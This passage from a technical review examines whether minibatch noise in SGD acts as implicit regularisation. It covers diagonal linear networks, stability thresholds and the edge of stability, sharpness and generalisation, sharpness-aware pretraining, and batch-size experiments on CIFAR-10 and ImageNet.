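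Even where minibatch noise persists, as it does on text, it does not necessarily favour flat regions consistently. Its covariance depends on the parameters in ways that the covariance of label noise does not. Damian and colleagues give an example in which minibatch SGD cycles forever, which could not happen if it were descending a fixed regularised loss.

### Diagonal linear networks

Minibatch noise can still influence the solution before the noise vanishes. Diagonal linear networks are the standard model for studying this. They extend the two-weight example to many inputs. The prediction is Σ_j c_j x_j, where each coefficient c_j is the product p_j q_j of two trainable weights. The model can represent only linear functions, but writing each coefficient as a product changes which linear function training finds.

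A step on a single example with prediction error e multiplies p_j² − q_j² by 1 − η²e²x_j². Over many steps, the shrinkage rate depends on the average of (e·x_j)². For full-batch gradient descent, it depends on the square of the average of e·x_j, which is smaller by the variance of e·x_j across examples. Minibatch noise therefore always adds to the shrinkage until every error reaches zero.

The size of the remaining difference p_j² − q_j² determines what kind of solution training finds. Without noise and with a very small learning rate, a small initial scale α leads to a perfect fit with nearly the smallest ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute coefficients), which usually has few nonzero coefficients. A large α leads to the smallest ℓ2 norm. Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, proved for a continuous-time model of SGD that noise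 acts like a smaller initial scale. With high probability, training reaches the solution that noiseless training would reach from

α · exp(−2η · s_j · I),

where s_j is the mean square of input j over the training set and I is the training loss summed over time. With s_j = 1, η = 0.1 and I = 5, the effective scale is 37% of the real one. A run whose loss falls more slowly has a larger I and so a stronger bias.

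Pesme and colleagues ran simulations with 40 examples and 100 coefficients, of which only five had nonzero true values. SGD reached a lower test loss than gradient descent over a wide range of initial scales, often by more than a factor of ten. They describe the benefit of noise as systematic, but it depends on the true coefficients being sparse.

Label noise gives the same preference more strongly, because the shrinkage never stops. When the fit is perfect and p_j and q_j are equal in magnitude, the Hessian trace is 2·Σ_j s_j|c_j|. This is a weighted ℓ1 norm, so the flattest fits tend to be sparse. HaoChen and colleagues had already proved in *Shape Matters* that label-noise SGD recovers sparse true coefficients in this model. In the first section's regression example, with input (1, 2) and target 5, the weighted norm is 2|c_1| + 8|c_2|. It is smallest among perfect fits at (5, 0), while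 gradient descent on an ordinary linear model ends at (1, 2). The flatter solution, (5, 0), is better if only the first input matters and worse if both do.

These proofs mostly assume small learning rates. García Malaxechebarría, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, removed that assumption for one-pass training on Gaussian inputs. As the number of coefficients grows, SGD's population loss and Hessian trace follow deterministic curves, even at learning rates above the convergence limit. In their simulations at large learning rates, the loss sometimes rose sharply but temporarily while the trace fell, so training moved to a flatter region. They also cite theory in which larger learning rates improve SGD's solution in sparse regression but harm gradient descent's, which suggests that a large learning rate helps in combination with noise.

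### The stability limit in one dimension

Curvature also limits where an optimiser can stay. On the loss hθ²/2, gradient descent multiplies θ by 1 − ηh at every step. The size of this factor is below 1 only if

h < 2/η.

With a learning rate of η = 0.1, gradient descent converges to a minimum with curvature 15, overshooting it at each step but halving its distance. It diverges from a minimum with curvature 25, because each step takes it to the other side and 1.5 times as far away.

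Now suppose that every minibatch loss has its minimum at zero but the curvature varies between minibatches, with mean h and variance s². Each step multiplies θ by 1 − η times the curvature of the current minibatch. The mean of θ² is then multiplied by (1 − ηh)² + η²s², which is below 1 only if

h + s²/h < 2/η.

The noise therefore lowers the highest average curvature at which SGD is stable. Since s² is proportional to 1/b, SGD with smaller batches is stable only at flatter minima. If half the minibatches have curvature 5 and half have 15, gradient descent is stable up to η = 0.2 but SGD only up to 0.16. At η = 0.18, each step of gradient descent shrinks the distance from the minimum by 20%, while each step of SGD increases the mean square distance by 45%.

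Most SGD runs in this example would still converge, because a minibatch with curvature 5 shrinks the distance to the minimum tenfold, while one with curvature 15 enlarges it only 1.7-fold. The mean grows because of rare runs that draw many sharp minibatches in a row. But in a neural network, one such streak can move the parameters out of the valley permanently.

The effect depends on curvature differing between minibatches. If all minibatches had the same curvature and only their minima differed, the noise would make θ jitter around the average minimum, but the stability limit on curvature would remain 2/η.

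*Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD* (2023) extends the calculation to many dimensions and gives the exact threshold. In the paper's test of this threshold, a network started from large weights, in a region too sharp to be stable, so SGD had to move until it found a stable minimum. For very small batches, the final sharpness was far from 2/η. For batches of about 32 or more, it was almost the same as for full-batch gradient descent. Stability alone may therefore explain little of the difference between a batch of 128 and one of 5,000.

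### The edge of stability

Cohen and colleagues showed in 2021 that neural networks often train close to the stability limit under full-batch gradient descent. The largest curvature S rises during training, a process called progressive sharpening, until it reaches about 2/η, where η is the learning rate. It then stays near that value while the loss keeps falling unevenly. The learning rate therefore largely determines how sharp the final solution is, and a larger learning rate gives a flatter solution even without gradient noise.

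With minibatches, S levels off below 2/η, at a height that depends on the batch size. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, looked for another quantity that would level off at 2/η. They found one that they named Batch Sharpness,

E[ĝ·Ĥĝ] / E[‖ĝ‖²],

where Ĥ is the Hessian of the minibatch loss and the averages run over minibatches. It measures the curvature of each minibatch's own loss along that minibatch's own gradient. With the full batch it reduces to the curvature along the full gradient.

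They trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers, a five-layer convolutional network and ResNet-14 on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, with squared-error loss. Batch Sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed there at every batch size, while S settled lower for smaller batches. Raising the learning rate or reducing the batch size partway through training caused a spike in the loss, after which Batch Sharpness returned to the new 2/η and S settled at a lower level. Lowering the learning rate restarted the sharpening. These interventions are better evidence of a stability limit than the levels alone, because S had been below 2/η throughout and would not have predicted the spikes.

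Their theorem is less well supported. It states that minibatch gradients grow exponentially when Batch Sharpness exceeds 2/η by more than a small allowance. In the example with curvatures 5 and 15, Batch Sharpness is 14. At η = 0.15 the threshold is 13.3, yet the mean square distance from the minimum still falls by 19% per step. Scaling up all the curvatures and reducing η to match makes the allowance negligible and gives the same 19% fall. (This check is not in the paper.) The 2/η level is therefore best treated as an experimental regularity.

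Andreyev and Beneventano also compared minibatch SGD, at a batch size of 16, with full-batch gradient descent plus artificial noise. Randomly reweighting the training examples kept S well below 2/η, as minibatches do, but Gaussian noise with a similar spread in each parameter did not. This agrees with the one-dimensional calculation, in which noise matters through the variation in curvature. It also limits what SDEs can explain, because they usually represent the loss by its average curvature.

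Momentum lowers the sharpness limit for small batches and raises it for large ones. In *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026) found that Batch Sharpness, here with the ratio averaged over minibatches, levelled off near 2(1 − β)/η for small batches and near 2(1 + β)/η for large ones. At η = 0.01 and β = 0.9, these levels are 20 and 380, compared with 200 without momentum. With small batches, momentum amplifies the noise and acts like a learning rate of η/(1 − β). With large batches, it damps the oscillations that cause instability. In their experiments on 8,000 images, small batches had at most 16 examples. Much practical training on CIFAR-10 lies between the two cases.

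### The sharpness gap

Andreyev and Beneventano left open why S settles below 2/η. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, derived a formula for the gap,

ΔS = ηβσ_u² / (4α).

Here u is the sharpest direction, the eigenvector of H that belongs to S. The other symbols are:

- σ_u², the variance of the minibatch gradient noise along u, which is proportional to 1/b;
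- α, the rate of progressive sharpening, −g·∇S, or how fast a small gradient step raises S;
- β, the squared length of the part of ∇S perpendicular to u, which measures how strongly oscillations reduce the sharpness. It has nothing to do with momentum or with Adam's β1 and β2.

The argument extends earlier work by Damian and colleagues on full-batch training. Let x be the displacement along u and y the difference between S and 2/η. Each step changes them to approximately

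x ← −(1 + ηy)·x − η·(noise along u) and y ← y + η(α − βx²/2).

Gradient steps raise the sharpness at rate α, while oscillations along u lower it in proportion to x². These effects balance when the mean of x² is 2α/β. Without noise, oscillations of this size persist only if y is about zero. Noise adds η²σ_u² to the mean of x² at each step, so the oscillations must otherwise shrink by the same amount to keep that mean constant, which requires a negative y. Setting −2ηy · 2α/β equal to η²σ_u² gives the gap, y = −ηβσ_u²/(4α). The noise thus maintains the oscillations that hold the sharpness down. The formula for y assumes that α and β stay constant and that x² and y are nearly uncorrelated.

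Liao and colleagues tested the prediction on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared-error loss and η = 0.01, so that 2/η is 200.

| Network | S, full batch | S, batch of 50 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, tanh | 207.8 | 190.8 | 17 |
| Convolutional | 202 | 131 | 71 |

A fully connected network with ReLU units had a gap of 16. For the tanh network, the gap fell as b^(−1.27), faster than the predicted b^(−1). Most of the difference arose because the noise variance also fell faster than predicted, as b^(−1.21). This is partly due to sampling without replacement, which gives a batch of 1,000 from 5,000 images 20% less noise variance than the 1/b rule implies.

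Andreyev and Beneventano found no power law for the gap, but they measured it from 2/η. Liao and colleagues measured it from the level that full-batch training reached. That level was 207.8, and training with a batch size of 1,000 reached 207.4, so the gap at that batch size is small and positive by one definition and negative by the other. The choice of baseline may explain some of the disagreement.

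The formula predicts how the gap changes with batch size, but not how large the gap is. α was often negative when measured along the SGD path, which makes the predicted gap negative. Liao and colleagues attribute this to measuring α at oscillating points rather than on the theory's smooth reference path. With batches of 200, the gap fell from 4.27 at η = 0.005 to 2.29 at η = 0.02, whereas the factor η would make it grow if α and β stayed fixed, so α and β must change with the learning rate too.

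The effect disappeared with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models. In the same convolutional network, S peaked at around 95 and then fell to about 15, far below 2/η, and changing the batch size or training on the full batch made no clear difference. The main experiments of Andreyev and Beneventano also used squared error, so the evidence that minibatch noise lowers S through stability comes from small image tasks with a less common loss.

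### Whether flat minima generalise better

Researchers have long associated small batches with flat minima and flat minima with better test accuracy. The second link is more doubtful. Dinh and colleagues objected in 2017 that rescaling a network's weights can change the sharpness of a minimum without changing the network's predictions. In a ReLU network, for example, multiplying the weights into a unit by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged.

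The two-weight model has the same property. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give pq = 1, so they have the same test error. Moving each weight by up to 0.1 can raise the loss to 0.022 for the first pair and 0.52 for the second. A sharp minimum can therefore generalise as well as a flat one. A theory that links flatness to generalisation needs either a measure of flatness that such rescaling does not change or an argument that training does not reach the rescaled weights.

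Kwon and colleagues proposed such a measure in 2021, adaptive sharpness, which allows each weight to move in proportion to its size. If each weight can change by up to 10%, pq can rise to 1.21 and the loss to 0.022 from either pair. Adaptive sharpness therefore avoids the rescaling problem, but this does not show that it predicts test accuracy.

In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023), Andriushchenko and colleagues computed several versions of adaptive sharpness for networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and for fine-tuned language and image models. Sharpness did not correlate well with generalisation. It correlated instead with training settings such as the learning rate, which helped accuracy in some setups and harmed it in others. In several cases, sharper models did better on data from a different distribution than the training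 set.

This is roughly what the edge of stability predicts. If S settles near 2/η, sharpness mostly reflects the chosen learning rate, which also affects generalisation in other ways. The diagonal network gives a second reason for mixed correlations, because its flattest solutions are sparse and sparsity helps only on some data. Flatness could still improve generalisation in particular settings. For example, Foret and colleagues improved test accuracy with a method that minimises sharpness directly. But a lower S after small-batch training is not by itself evidence of better generalisation, so accuracy has to be compared directly.

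### Sharpness after pretraining

Flatness may matter more when developers change the weights after training, for example by fine-tuning the model or quantising the weights to fewer bits. These changes act on the weights, so two models with the same predictions can respond differently. If a change moves the parameters by Δ and the gradient is small, the loss on the original data rises by about ½·Δ·HΔ, where H is the Hessian. This is half the squared length of Δ times the curvature in its direction.

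Springer and colleagues reported in 2025 that, past a certain point, longer pretraining improved the base model but worsened the model after fine-tuning. Watts, Li and colleagues asked whether pretraining to a flatter minimum would help in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026). They trained language models with 20 to 150 million parameters on 4 to 192 billion tokens, using either AdamW or SAM, the sharpness-minimising method of Foret and colleagues. They then fine-tuned each model on five datasets and measured how much its loss on the pretraining data rose.

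For the 60-million-parameter model with the longest pretraining, fine-tuning on computer code raised the pretraining loss by 0.5 after AdamW and by 0.1 after SAM, at the same fine-tuning loss. SAM models had similar or slightly worse pretraining loss, but Watts and colleagues found that they forgot less even than AdamW models with equal pretraining loss. At high token budgets, rounding the weights to four bits raised the loss a third to a half as much after SAM as after AdamW. Raising the peak learning rate, up to ten times the rate that gave the best base model, had a similar effect, as did shortening the final learning-rate decay.

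Watts and colleagues also applied SAM to OLMo-2-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, for a final 50 billion tokens. The resulting base model scored 42.9 on a benchmark suite, against 43.2 with the standard recipe. However, it lost 22% to 35% less performance than the standard model after fine-tuning on three of four datasets, and 40% less after four-bit quantisation. SAM showed no benefit when the model was fine-tuned on the fourth dataset, which contained music data.

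Curvature measurements partly support the explanation. Curvature in the direction of fine-tuning was lower after pretraining with SAM or with higher learning rates. But the quadratic formula usually overestimated the forgetting, especially after long pretraining, so it works better as a rough upper limit than as a prediction. Watts and colleagues varied the optimiser, the learning rate and its schedule, but not the batch size. Their results suggest that flatness is valuable in pretraining, but do not show that minibatch noise produces it.

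Effects were smaller or less consistent in other recent measurements. *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026) compares optimisers by how much four-bit quantisation raises the perplexity of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Adding a sharpness-aware step reduced the increase from 10.96% to 10.20% for Muon and from 11.12% to about 10.4% for AdamW. It did not reduce the increase for SGD. The choice of base optimiser mattered more than the sharpness-aware step.

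*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) confirms that forgetting after fine-tuning grows as pretraining continues, and links it to sharpness that rises when the learning rate decays. A direct test in a partial pretraining run of the three-billion-parameter SmolLM3 did not reproduce this rise. Sharpness was similar with and without a decay after 1,000 steps, and if anything it fell slightly. The run used different data from the original and, at only 2,000 steps, may have been too short to show the effect.

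## Experiments on repeated passes over the data

It is hard to tell whether minibatch noise helps by training the same network with small and large batches and comparing test accuracy, because changing the batch size changes more than the noise.

Changing the batch size changes the number of updates in a fixed number of epochs. On the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, 200 epochs give about 78,000 updates with batches of 128 but only about 2,400 with batches of 4,096. The best learning rate also changes, and a poor learning rate can reduce accuracy more than a poor batch size. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation. SGD with standard settings reached 84.3% test accuracy, and doubling the learning rate raised that to 90.1%.

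Two runs may also fit the training data to different degrees. If the large-batch run ends with a higher training loss, its lower test accuracy may reflect poor optimisation and not missing regularisation. Equal training accuracy doesn't show that the runs fit the data equally well, because the loss keeps falling after the network classifies every training image correctly. Batch normalisation adds another difference. It uses the mean and variance of the current batch, so a larger batch changes what the network computes.

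No design removes all these differences. Runs with the same number of epochs differ in their number of updates, and runs with the same number of updates differ in how often the network sees each example. Training until the loss stops improving lets both vary.

### Sharp minima or too few updates

Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, trained six networks with Adam, using batches of either 256 examples or 10% of the training set. They trained each network from five random starting points at each batch size, until the loss stopped improving. They also measured a variant of ℓ∞ sharpness, defined as the largest increase in the loss, as a percentage of one plus the loss, when each weight w can move by up to 0.001·(|w| + 1).

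| Network and data | Training accuracy, 256 / 10% | Test accuracy, 256 / 10% | Sharpness, 256 / 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST digits | 99.7 / 99.9 | 98.0 / 97.8 | 1.2 / 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT speech | 100.0 / 98.4 | 64.0 / 59.5 | 1.4 / 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 99.9 / 99.7 | 80.0 / 77.3 | 29 / 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 89.2 / 87.3 | 8.7 / 925 |
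| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 99.6 / 99.9 | 49.6 / 46.5 | 30 / 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 99.1 / 99.6 | 63.1 / 57.8 | 13 / 422 |

Large batches gave lower test accuracy than small batches in every case, by 0.2 to 5.3 points, and their minima were 9 to 220 times as sharp. Test accuracy did not peak and then decline during training, so stopping earlier would not have closed the gap. Keskar and colleagues proposed that minibatch noise pushes the parameters out of sharp basins until they reach one flat enough to stay in, and that large batches have too little noise for this. Test accuracy dropped sharply above a batch size of about 500 for the shallow CIFAR-10 network and about 15,000 for the speech network.

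The noise also had to act for some time to improve accuracy. Keskar and colleagues saved the weights after each epoch of a small-batch run and started a large-batch run from each saved copy. Large-batch runs from the first few copies did not improve accuracy and still ended in sharp minima.

On CIFAR-10, a batch of 256 gives 195 updates per epoch and a batch of 5,000 gives ten. Training until the loss stopped improving removed most of the difference in fit, but not the other differences. The link between sharpness and the accuracy gap was weaker than the table suggests. In preliminary tests, data augmentation and adversarial training (training on deliberately perturbed inputs) narrowed the gap, but the large-batch minima remained relatively sharp.

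Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, attributed the worse generalisation of large-batch training to its smaller number of updates. They found that, at every batch size, the weights' distance from their starting point grew with the logarithm of the number of updates, so the number of updates needed to reach a given distance grows exponentially with that distance. If wide minima lie far from the start, a large-batch run with few updates does not reach them. The argument is informal and assumes that wide minima generalise better.

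They made three changes to large-batch training of ResNet44 and similar image networks:

- They raised the learning rate in proportion to √b. The noise variance of one SGD update is about η²Σ/b, so this keeps it constant. Going from 128 to 4,096 examples multiplies the learning rate by 5.7, where the linear scaling rule would multiply it by 32.
- They computed batch-normalisation statistics on small blocks within the large batch, a method they called ghost batch normalisation.
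- They stretched the schedule so that the large-batch run took as many updates as the small-batch run.

Adjusting the learning rate and using ghost batch normalisation together reduced the gap from about 5% to between 1% and 2%. Adding the longer schedule closed the gap completely. Hoffer and colleagues concluded that large batches have no inherent disadvantage.

The conclusion holds for the networks tested, but the experiment does not separate the effect of the number of updates from the effect of noise. The large-batch run has the same variance per update and the same number of updates as the small-batch run, so it receives as much noise in total. Another result from the same paper suggests that noise matters. Multiplying each example's gradient by a random factor with mean 1 and variance proportional to b worked about as well as raising the learning rate. Dropout and label noise, which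 change the structure of the covariance as well as its size, did not help.

On larger datasets, careful tuning alone did much to close the gap between large and small batches. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) reports that scaling the learning rate linearly with batch size, with a gradual warm-up, preserved ImageNet accuracy at batch sizes up to 8,192 images. In *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training* (2018), Shallue and colleagues argued that much of the reported advantage of small batches came from untuned learning rates at large batch sizes or from comparisons at equal epochs. By then, no study had shown an advantage for small batches at equal numbers of updates with a properly tuned learning rate.

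### Temperature and two kinds of run

Smith, Elsen and De (2020) set out to run that comparison in *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*. They call the ratio η/b the temperature, which becomes η/((1 − β)·b) with momentum. The SDE for SGD depends on the learning rate and batch size only through this ratio, so they predict that two runs with the same temperature and the same number of epochs should end with similar training loss and test accuracy.

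Raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size stops working once the learning rate approaches the stability limit, which is 2 divided by the largest curvature. Larger batches then have to train at a lower temperature. Smith and colleagues call training noise-dominated when gradient noise determines the best learning rate, and curvature-dominated when the stability limit does.

In one experiment, researchers trained a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. For each batch size they tried a grid of learning rates, ran each 15 times and averaged the best 12 runs. Up to a batch size of about 512, the best learning rate grew in proportion to the batch size, test accuracy stayed the same, and momentum made no difference. Beyond 512, the best learning rate for plain SGD stopped growing, accuracy fell, and momentum helped. Training loss also got worse, so this comparison at equal epochs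 doesn't show that noise regularises.

"Noise-dominated" here describes a whole training run, whereas in the earlier sections it described a single gradient component with r_j well below 1. A component can be noise-dominated even when the run is curvature-dominated. For example, a component with r_j = 0.1 at a batch size of 512 has r_j = 0.28 at 4,096, a batch size well inside the curvature-dominated range for runs. With Gaussian noise, the minibatch gradient then has the right sign for that component only 61% of the time. The learning rate also has no direct effect on r_j, whereas the regime of a run depends on how far the learning rate is from its limit.

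The comparison at equal updates is more informative. Smith and colleagues trained the same network for 9,765 updates at each batch size, with momentum, ghost batches of 64 and a separately tuned learning rate. The temperatures in the table follow from the best effective learning rate, η/(1 − β).

| Batch size | Epochs | Test accuracy | Training loss | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 50 | 93.5% | 0.232 | 0.0156 |
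| 512 | 100 | 94.2% | 0.171 | 0.0078 |
| 1,024 | 200 | 94.5% | 0.107 | 0.0078 |
| 2,048 | 400 | 94.9% | 0.058 | 0.0039 |
| 4,096 | 800 | 94.7% | 0.025 | 0.0039 |
| 8,192 | 1,600 | 94.6% | 0.017 | 0.0005 |
| 16,384 | 3,200 | 92.5% | 0.019 | 0.0020 |
| 32,768 | 6,400 | 89.9% | 0.039 | 0.0010 |

Increasing the batch size up to 2,048 improved both the fit to the training data and performance on the test set. At 32,768, test accuracy was five points worse than at 2,048 even though the training loss was lower, so poor optimisation can't explain the drop. Excessive training can't explain it either, at least at 16,384, because shorter runs at that batch size did no better. Very large batches also did worse on the test set for a larger Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-100, an autoencoder and an LSTM (a recurrent network for text). Smith and colleagues note that Shallue's team had already seen large batches do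 worse with ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and had argued that extra explicit regularisation could narrow that gap.

These results are the strongest evidence in the batch-size literature that noise can regularise, but the effect appears only at very large batch sizes. Accuracy barely changed between 2,048 and 8,192, which is about a sixth of the training set, and fell sharply only above that. Temperature does not explain the differences among the large batches either, since 8,192 had the lowest temperature but was more than two points more accurate than 16,384. The best learning rate was also eight times higher at 16,384 than at 8,192, so the largest batches may have suffered from unstable training as well as from a lack of noise.

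Smith and colleagues then fixed the batch size at 64 and varied the length of training from 50 to 6,400 epochs. The learning rate that minimised training loss fell rapidly as training got longer, while the one that maximised test accuracy fell only by half. When they tuned the initial and final learning rates separately, the best initial rate for test accuracy stayed constant beyond 400 epochs, while the best final rate kept falling. They infer that a certain temperature early in training helps generalisation, however long the training lasts.

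At a fixed batch size, though, raising the learning rate raises both the step size and the temperature. In the experiments on the modified loss, taking several small steps on each minibatch preserved the noise but not the accuracy, which suggests that the accuracy depended on the step size. Smith and colleagues also limit their conclusions to the architectures and the type of learning-rate schedule they tried.

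### How the threshold depends on the amount of data

The batch size at which temperature stops describing training depends on the size N of the training set. In *On the different regimes of stochastic gradient descent*, Sclocchi and Wyart (2023) calculated how this batch size grows with N for a linear classifier with many inputs, where the sign of one input x_1 determines the label and the others are irrelevant. The loss on an example is zero once the classifier is right by a margin κ, and training stops when every example reaches that margin.

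SGD noise gives the classifier random weights on the irrelevant inputs, with a total length proportional to η/b. To classify an example correctly, the weight on x_1 has to outweigh them, which is hardest when x_1 is close to zero. Suppose the density of examples near the boundary is proportional to |x_1|^χ. The share of examples with |x_1| below a small value z is then proportional to z^(χ+1), so the hardest of N examples lies at a distance of about N^(−γ), where

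γ = 1/(1 + χ).

The weight on x_1 must therefore grow to about (η/b)·N^γ. Three regimes follow:

| Regime | Condition | What determines the final weights |
|---|---|---|
| Noise-dominated | batch below about N^γ, η/b well above κ | temperature and amount of data |
| First-step-dominated | batch above about N^γ, large η | the first step, whose size is about η |
| Gradient descent | η/b below about κ | the margin |

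The boundary at N^γ comes from comparing the size of the first step, η, with the size of the weights needed in noisy training, (η/b)·N^γ. The first step is larger when b exceeds N^γ. If χ = 1, then γ = 1/2, and four times as much data doubles the critical batch size. Sclocchi and Wyart cite estimates of χ above zero for image datasets. With such values, the critical batch size grows more slowly than the dataset and becomes a smaller fraction of it.

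Experiments with a fully connected network on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 showed the same three regimes, with different test errors. The critical batch size again grew as a power of the training set size, so a threshold such as Smith and colleagues' 512 may not carry over to runs on a few thousand images. These experiments used the hinge loss, which stops producing gradients once the network fits the data with the required margin.

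In the gradient-descent regime, noise can dominate the individual minibatch gradients without dominating the path of training. With single-example batches and a small enough learning rate, most minibatch gradient signs can be close to random, yet the run follows the full-batch path because the noise averages out over many small steps.

### Noise that does not come from minibatches

If noise regularises, one can ask which of its properties matter. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Noisy Gradient Descent that Generalizes as SGD*, start from the fact that a minibatch gradient is a weighted sum of all N example gradients, in which the b chosen examples have weight 1/b and the rest have weight 0. They replaced these weights with other random weights that have the same mean, 1/N, and the same or nearly the same covariance:

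- Gaussian weights, which make the gradient noise Gaussian;
- independent weights of 1/b with probability b/N and 0 otherwise, so that the number of examples in a step varies;
- sparse Gaussian weights, which are nonzero only for a random subset of the examples.

They tested these on 1,000 FashionMNIST images with a small convolutional network, on 25,000 SVHN images with VGG-11, and on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. All of them reached about the same test accuracy as SGD, so the shape of the noise distribution mattered little. Malladi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they changed the noise in adaptive methods. Wu and colleagues also proved that, for linear regression, large-batch training with suitable random weights has the same upper bound on its population loss as small-batch SGD.

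The covariance of the noise matters. In a 2018 experiment by Zhu and colleagues, cited by Wu and colleagues, noise that was independent across gradient components did much worse than SGD. Randomly weighting the examples preserves the correlations between components, because each weight multiplies an example's whole gradient. Andreyev and Beneventano found the same contrast when they measured sharpness.

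In Wu and colleagues' tests, adding random weights to large-batch training closed its accuracy gap with small-batch training, including in a ResNet-18 run on CIFAR-10 with the usual training techniques. They tuned the strength of the added noise, so these tests did not check the theory's prediction of its size. The experiments show that other noise can replace minibatch noise, but they don't settle whether training needs any noise.

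### Full-batch training that matches SGD

Geiping and colleagues tried to remove minibatch noise without losing accuracy. Their baseline was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs with momentum, batches of 128, and random flips and crops. They then switched to the full gradient and changed the training recipe step by step. Batch normalisation still used blocks of 128 images, but the blocks never changed. The table gives the average of five runs for each recipe.

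| Training | Updates | Accuracy on held-out images |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same 300 epochs | 300 | 75.42% |
| + 3,000 epochs, higher learning rate with slow warm-up | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| + gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| + gradient penalty on blocks of 128, doubled learning rate | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| + penalty on blocks of 32 instead | 3,000 | 95.68% |

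Gradient clipping here limits the length of the full gradient to 0.25 without changing its direction. This shortens the steps where the gradient is large, which reduces the damage from sudden spikes in the loss. The penalty is η/4 times the average squared gradient length over the fixed blocks, as in the modified loss of shuffled SGD.

The longer schedule and clipping closed about 91% of the 20-point gap between SGD and the first full-batch run. The full-batch run then had a training loss similar to SGD's, so most of the original gap was a failure of optimisation. The remaining 1.85 points look like a difference in generalisation, and are close to the 2.4 points that Smith and colleagues' network lost between batch sizes of 2,048 and 16,384. The penalty and the higher learning rate it made useful closed this remaining gap.

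The same recipe slightly beat SGD on ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121, but was half a point worse on VGG-16. Random augmentation still added noise, so Geiping and colleagues also trained on a fixed set of ten altered copies of every image, generated in advance. Given the same initial weights, this full-batch run has no randomness. It reached 95.11%, against 95.20% for SGD on the same images.

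One reply is that the penalty imitates minibatch noise. Geiping and colleagues took it from the theory of minibatch SGD and computed it on blocks the size of minibatches. Adding it to SGD changed accuracy only from 95.70% to 95.81%, which is within the spread between runs and is what one would expect if SGD already had the same effect. On this reading, the experiment supports the theory of implicit regularisation, because the penalty replaces an effect of the noise. Geiping and colleagues partly agree, claiming that random minibatches are unnecessary but describing the noise as one way of obtaining a bias that an explicit term can also provide.

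The imitation is not exact, however. The penalty's strength followed the full-batch learning rate, which peaked at 0.8, against 0.1 for SGD, so at its peak the penalty was eight times as strong as the plain SGD formula would give for the baseline. SGD also reached the same 95.70% when it drew its minibatches independently, which fits the theory poorly because the average penalty in the modified loss arises only from shuffling without replacement. The explicit penalty can therefore replace the effect of minibatches in full-batch training, but minibatches may produce that effect differently, for example by making sharp regions unstable.

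Simple artificial noise did not work nearly as well as the penalty. In the original 300-step full-batch setting, additive noise lowered accuracy from 75.4% to 61.4%, and multiplicative noise raised it only to 79.3%. Geiping and colleagues tested one level of each kind of noise, without the longer schedule or clipping, so these results are weak evidence about what well-chosen noise could do.

### Reading two comparisons from 2026

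Recent small-scale experiments still show an advantage for small batches. Johannsen (2026), in *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, trained a convolutional network with 814,000 parameters on CIFAR-10 for 80 epochs, with momentum, no weight decay and five random seeds. Every SGD run reached 100% training accuracy. The paper describes the learning rate as proportional to the batch size, but the listed values depart from this at the smallest and largest batch sizes.

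| Batch size | Learning rate | η/b, in units of 0.00001 | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.005 | 15.6 | 85.52% |
| 64 | 0.0075 | 11.7 | 85.47% |
| 128 | 0.01 | 7.8 | 84.72% |
| 256 | 0.02 | 7.8 | 84.74% |
| 512 | 0.04 | 7.8 | 84.28% |
| 1,024 | 0.08 | 7.8 | 84.17% |
| 2,048 | 0.10 | 4.9 | 83.27% |

Accuracy was 2.25 points higher with batch size 32 than with 2,048, a gap far larger than the spread between seeds. But the smaller batch also had 3.2 times the temperature and took about 125,000 updates, against about 2,000 for the larger. Between batch sizes 128 and 1,024, where the temperature was constant, accuracy fell by only 0.55 points. The other 1.7 points were lost between 32 and 128 and between 1,024 and 2,048, where batch size and temperature changed together. This is consistent with a benefit from higher temperature, but each batch size was run at only one learning rate,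 so it is unclear whether the large batches would have caught up with better tuning.

Johannsen's full-batch run is much weaker evidence. It reached 32.71% test accuracy, which Johannsen presents as a sign of how important randomness is. But the run used only 5,000 images and a learning rate of 0.001, and its training accuracy was 36.7%. If it lasted the same 80 epochs as the others, it took 80 updates. Because the network had not fitted its training data, the run can't show which of the good fits an optimiser tends to find. Its generalisation gap, about 4 points, was the smallest in the experiment. Geiping and colleagues' full-batch run also did badly until they gave it more updates and a suitable training recipe.

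The sharpness measurements have a similar problem. The largest curvature was 0.19 after training with batches of 32 and 2.24 with batches of 1,024. If the loss was cross-entropy, as is usual for classifiers, curvature falls toward zero as the network becomes more confident on its training examples. A run with many more updates may therefore end with lower curvature simply because it has fitted the data more tightly.

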